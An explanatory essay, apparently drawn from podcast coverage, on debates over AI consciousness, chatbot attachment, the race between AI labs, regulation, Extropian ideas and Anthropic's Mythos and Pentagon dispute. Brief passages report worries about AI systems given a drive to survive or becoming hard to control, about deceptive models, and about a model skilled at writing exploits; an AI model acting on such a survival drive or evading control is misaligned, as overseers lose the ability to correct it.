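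Neither side can run an experiment that would settle the question. Everything known to be conscious is alive, which fits Seth's view, but it also evolved and has a nervous system, and the known cases don't show which of these features matters. Seth himself treats the question as one of likelihood. Kossowska (2026), in *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*, reports that he said in a 2026 TED talk that conscious AI was very unlikely and also a really bad idea.

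### Attachment to chatbots

Eugenia Kuyda's experience suggests that many people will believe chatbots are conscious before the question is settled. She founded Replika, which offers companion chatbots, after building a chatbot from the messages of a friend who had died. In 2022 she told Reuters that the company heard almost every day from users who believed their companion was sentient. She said these people were not delusional, and were describing their experience. In February 2023 Replika stopped its chatbots from having erotic conversations. Many users reacted as though they had lost a partner, and the company restored the feature for existing customers the next month.

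Kuyda bases her case for these relationships on how they affect people, not on whether chatbots are conscious. She told The Verge in 2024 that it was fine for people to marry chatbots if this made them happier in the long run. This standard leaves a company whose income depends on attachment to judge whether the attachment is good for its customers.

The philosopher Henry Shevlin thinks that relationships like these may decide how society treats AI. The episode notes call him the director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but he was a staff member who helped run its teaching. In *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status* (2024), he argues that consciousness researchers have no agreed way to determine whether a machine is conscious. They developed their theories by studying humans, and they disagree about how closely a machine would have to resemble a human brain to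 be conscious. Many users already sincerely treat chatbots as minds. Shevlin expects that if anything settles the debate, it will be a shift in public attitudes as these relationships become closer and more common.

There is some early support for this. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), and 67% thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some degree of experience. More frequent users attributed more experience to it. This doesn't show that using ChatGPT changes people's views, since people inclined to see a mind in it may also be keener to use it. Even if Shevlin is right about how the question will be settled, the answer could be wrong.

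### Rules against cruelty to AI

Being wrong about whether machines are conscious could do harm either way. The hosts of London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed Seth, warn that people might create conscious machines without realising it, and then enslave or torture them. If machines have no experiences, people who protect them will make sacrifices for no benefit, and perhaps make the machines harder to control.

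Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. On 8 October 2026 it nonetheless announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, effective 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) explains that the ban covers only extreme cases and leaves users free to lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Because such a narrow ban restricts users very little, even a small chance that the models can suffer might justify it.

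Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, says AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. He has called efforts to protect their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in December 2026. He argues that models will become very hard to control if developers tell them during training that their welfare matters. His argument is close to Bengio's worry that someone will deliberately give an AI a drive to survive, and it would be a reason for caution even if Suleyman were wrong about consciousness.

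The objection applies more to training than to Anthropic's ban, which restricts what customers do and doesn't require anyone to teach a model to value itself. But training and the ban are hard to separate, because models learn from public text, which now includes the announcement of the ban and the argument about it.

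## Why companies race to build AI that they call dangerous

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit founded by Dan Hendrycks, organised the statement. All three companies kept building more capable models. Murgia and Thornhill gave "The Utopians" the subtitle "Why are AI companies building machines they think could destroy humanity?" Hendrycks and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, both took the danger seriously but disagreed about whether a careful company could reduce it by joining the race.

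### The case for careful builders

Clark left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the founders believed models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give a model good values.

If both are true, powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, and it matters who does. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some of the worst problems may appear only in very capable models. For instance, researchers can't learn how to catch deception by studying a model too weak to deceive them. Training the most capable models is very expensive, so a company that wants to study them needs customers and investors. It can then also set an example for other companies. In a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed by The Singju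 Post, Amodei said that Anthropic had often led on safety and that other companies had often followed.

Clark told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone, and that they needed to be able to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In a 2026 interview, the journalist Derek Thompson asked him what right a private business has to build AI for profit if it might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In 2023 Clark had argued that governments should gain more control, but his position allowed Anthropic to keep building AI while they caught up.

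### How competition undercuts caution

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argue that competition to build AI can produce a disaster that none of the competitors wants. A company that slows down to make its product safer may lose customers to a less careful rival, so every company has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer to go slowly together.

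They give examples from older industries. Ford rushed out the Pinto in the early 1970s to compete with imported cars, and its fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Boeing hurried to match a new Airbus with the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. The Boeing case also counts against LeCun's expectation that AI will become safe as aircraft did, because competition led to fatal mistakes even in a closely regulated industry with decades of experience.

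The paper adds that companies will hand more decisions to AI systems because companies that require human approval will be slower. This could leave people dependent on systems they no longer understand, even if no machine seizes power.

Clark and Hendrycks could both be right about the effects they describe, so the overall result depends on which effect is larger. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if an ordinary company leads the race and 10% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a one-in-four chance of leading would lower the overall risk to 17.5%. But if its arrival makes every company hurry, adding three percentage points whoever leads, the risk is 20.5% and the newcomer should have stayed out.

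Anthropic's record gives some support to Hendrycks's prediction. The company had a version of Claude in 2022 but at first kept it for research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It released Claude in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That September it promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped the central promise of that policy, and that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead.

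### What governments should regulate

Hendrycks doesn't think the companies can solve this problem by being more virtuous. His paper recommends legally enforced safety standards, agreements between countries and eventually public control of the most general AI systems. A rule that binds everyone removes the advantage of cutting corners, as long as governments can enforce it.

LeCun opposed regulating AI research and development, but had no such objection to regulating products that use AI. He told the FT in October 2023 that rules on research and development would strengthen the largest companies and weaken competition, and that some of those companies were using safety as a pretext. Meta, his employer, gave away models that anyone could download and modify, and strict licensing could have ended that.

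Bender also rejected the talk of extinction, but she wanted more regulation. In March 2023 she, Timnit Gebru and two others who had written the "stochastic parrots" paper with them published a reply to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They wanted companies to disclose what data they train models on, label synthetic text and images, and answer for the harm their products do. They were concerned with harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the use of people's writing and pictures without permission, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Most of those rules would also help someone worried about extinction, since regulators can't judge a model they know nothing about. The two camps compete for politicians' attention more than they disagree about what the law should say.

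SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm. An organisation linked to Hendrycks's centre co-sponsored it, and LeCun campaigned against it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The cost threshold would have spared small companies, which weakens LeCun's objection, although he also worried about the effect on people who built on the large models that Meta gave away.

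LeCun has since repeated the charge. When Anthropic warned in November 2025 about a cyberattack that used its AI, he wrote that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating the public, according to Fortune (2025). He meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into restricting freely available models. In June 2025, Amodei had argued against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A company with sincere fears would oppose such a ban, but so would one that expected to cope with regulation better than its rivals. Anthropic's motives are therefore hard to infer from its lobbying, and its warnings could be accurate even if they are self-interested.

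### The Extropians and their influence

Commercial interest doesn't explain why anyone set out to build human-level AI when it looked like a poor investment. "Transhumanism etc." looks for the reason in the ideas of the Extropians, who shared them on an email list from the early 1990s. Their name comes from extropy, the opposite of entropy. In the extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society, Murgia explains it as the idea that things can get better instead of sliding into chaos.

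In another extract, the Genetic Literacy Project's *Intelligence explosion* (2024), Anders Sandberg, who calls himself an Extropian, says Extropians hoped that people would take control of their own evolution, improve their bodies and minds, perhaps connect those minds through technology, and settle other planets. Murgia adds that they also hoped to escape death and upload their brains to the cloud. Some arranged for a company to freeze their bodies after death, in case later generations could revive them.

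AI mattered because it might quickly bring all of this within reach. Sandberg reasons that people can build smart machines, so a machine that can do roughly what people do could build smarter ones, which could build smarter ones still. He says this might lead to an "intelligence explosion". That would also require machines to get better at building their successors faster than the remaining problems get harder. Otherwise, progress could continue for a long time without an explosion.

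Members of the list also discussed fears about AI early on. Yudkowsky, who now wants to stop the race, joined the list as a teenager and at first wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

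Murgia and Thornhill say that Connor Leahy and Gebru both worry about the Extropians' continued influence, but Leahy and Gebru give nearly opposite reasons in their own writing. Leahy shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction. *The Compendium* (2024), which he wrote with four others, argues that the race is driven largely by people who expect AI to bring about utopia and don't trust anyone else to build it. On that view, Anthropic's belief that it must be at the front contributes to the danger, because every company can believe the same about itself.

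Gebru doubts that human-level AI is a sensible goal. She and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism, Extropianism and five related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They discussed these movements at an event that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In a 2024 paper they trace the movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist. Racist messages also appeared on the Extropians' list. In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the institute where Sandberg worked, apologised for a 1996 message in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people.

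Gebru also objects on engineering grounds. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device under the conditions in which people will use it. Nobody can list those conditions for a machine meant to do everything, so she thinks nobody can show that it is safe. She prefers systems built for one well-defined task.

The usual reply to the historical argument is that an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. Newport likewise traces talk of rogue AI to communities that used expected value (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) to justify spending a lot on preventing very rare disasters. That history explains why these communities took an interest early, but it doesn't show whether their argument is right. Bengio reached a conclusion similar to theirs after a career in neural networks, once he had seen what ChatGPT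 could do.

The reply works against anyone who dismisses the risk because Extropians discussed it first. It is a weaker answer to Leahy and Gebru, who also ask why a few people feel entitled to risk everyone's future. Someone who expects AI to abolish death will accept a larger risk than someone who expects a better search engine, and the public never agreed to either risk. Gebru's point about testing doesn't depend on the history of these ideas.

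### The battle of the AI labs

By 2026, the race could be explained without a belief in utopia. Murad Ahmed's season, "The battle of the AI labs", treats it mainly as a contest between businesses and the men who run them. His guests are FT reporters, who assess the companies from outside.

The Financial Times describes Google DeepMind as a laggard with plenty of cash, its own chips and some of the best researchers. Murgia and Stephen Morris, the paper's San Francisco bureau chief, discuss its comeback. The OpenAI episode is about whether Altman is the right leader for a company that is losing its early lead. Colleagues have left to found rivals, and co-founders have taken him to court. Elon Musk's xAI is behind both companies and hopes to get money from the stock market listing of his rocket company, SpaceX. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who had bet on virtual worlds, is spending hundreds of billions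 of dollars to catch up.

Meta is the best evidence that money and rivalry are enough to draw a company into the race. In 2023, its chief AI scientist thought that fears of extinction were misplaced and that language models were a dead end, yet the company now promises "personal superintelligence". Whatever its scientists believe, an advertising business can't safely ignore a technology that might replace its products.

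Governments reason the same way. Two 2024 seasons of *FT Tech Tonic* covered the race between countries. James Kynge reported first on China's drive for technological supremacy, including the smuggling of advanced chips for AI research, and then on the global struggle to control chipmaking. American companies often cite China as a reason not to slow down, as Amodei does in the Anthropic episode.

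### Mythos and the Pentagon

The season opened on 6 May with the Financial Times' *AI Labs* (2026) episode "Are Anthropic really the good guys?", in which Ahmed talked to Thornhill and Cristina Criddle, who covers AI from San Francisco. They began with Mythos, which Anthropic had intended as the next general version of Claude. Tests showed it was extremely good at hacking. Criddle said earlier models could already find flaws in software, but Mythos was also good at writing exploits, the programs attackers use to take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, so they could repair their systems before criminals had anything similar.

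Mythos alarmed central bankers, ministers and regulators, many of whom wanted access to it. Critics said that Anthropic was stirring up fear to sell its product, and readers accused the FT of helping. Amodei laughed when Thornhill put the charge to him over lunch, and Thornhill thought it would be an odd way to market a product. Criddle took the cynics more seriously. She said that other models could do much of the same work, including Anthropic's previous one, which anybody could use. She also pointed out that Bloomberg had found a group with unauthorised access to Mythos, so the restrictions had already failed once.

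The dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as marketing. The Department of Defense already used Claude and wanted new terms permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Officials thought it absurd for a private company to dictate terms to a democratic government. They declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened all its federal contracts, and the company went to court.

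Thornhill warned against concluding that Amodei was a pacifist. Amodei wants democracies to reach human-level AI before China does, and hopes they can use Mythos to weaken authoritarian governments. Anthropic was therefore willing to lose business over two uses of its models while supporting the wider race. The technology newsletter Stratechery's article collection *Anthropic* is less sympathetic, arguing that the company's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively and even to challenge the government.

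Thornhill expected investors to gradually turn Anthropic into an ordinary company, however noble its founders' purpose. Staying at the front of AI development takes enormous amounts of money, computing power and data, and each new shareholder expects a return. Criddle wondered whether research with no obvious commercial value, such as the work on model welfare, would survive. She also noted that Anthropic's staff rarely leave and that many give part of their pay to charity, which may slow the change Thornhill expected.

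Anthropic has some legal protection against this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. In 2023 it also described a trust that would eventually appoint most of the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. But Anthropic still has to raise money for its next model under both arrangements.

### The flotation and the training delay

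Thornhill doubted that Anthropic could go public during a dispute with the government, but the dispute didn't stop the company from going public in November 2026.

The flotation adds to the pressure that Thornhill described, because Anthropic now has to justify its share price to the public. The podcast had said that revenue might reach $100 billion in 2026, after growing about tenfold in each of the two previous years. Growth like that can't last, and the episode raised the question of how soon it would slow and whether rivals would win over Anthropic's business customers. Stratechery judged the core business very profitable but warned that competition might eliminate all the profits, and that Anthropic would keep issuing new shares, which would shrink existing investors' stakes.

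Investors had reasons to be nervous. The Financial Times' *FT Tech Tonic* page lists no further season on AI companies between June and early November, but it includes a discussion from the paper's September festival about whether the AI boom was a bubble. By then, AI-related investments accounted for up to half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

In the same month, Amodei announced a delay to training. Investors in a fast-growing company would be unlikely to ask for one, which suggests that they don't yet decide everything at Anthropic.

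But if one company delays, its rivals don't have to stop, and by Hendrycks's argument they would use the time to catch up. Keeping a finished model off the market for long would be a harder test of Anthropic's independence, because the model would earn nothing from customers who couldn't use it, and they could buy from a competitor.
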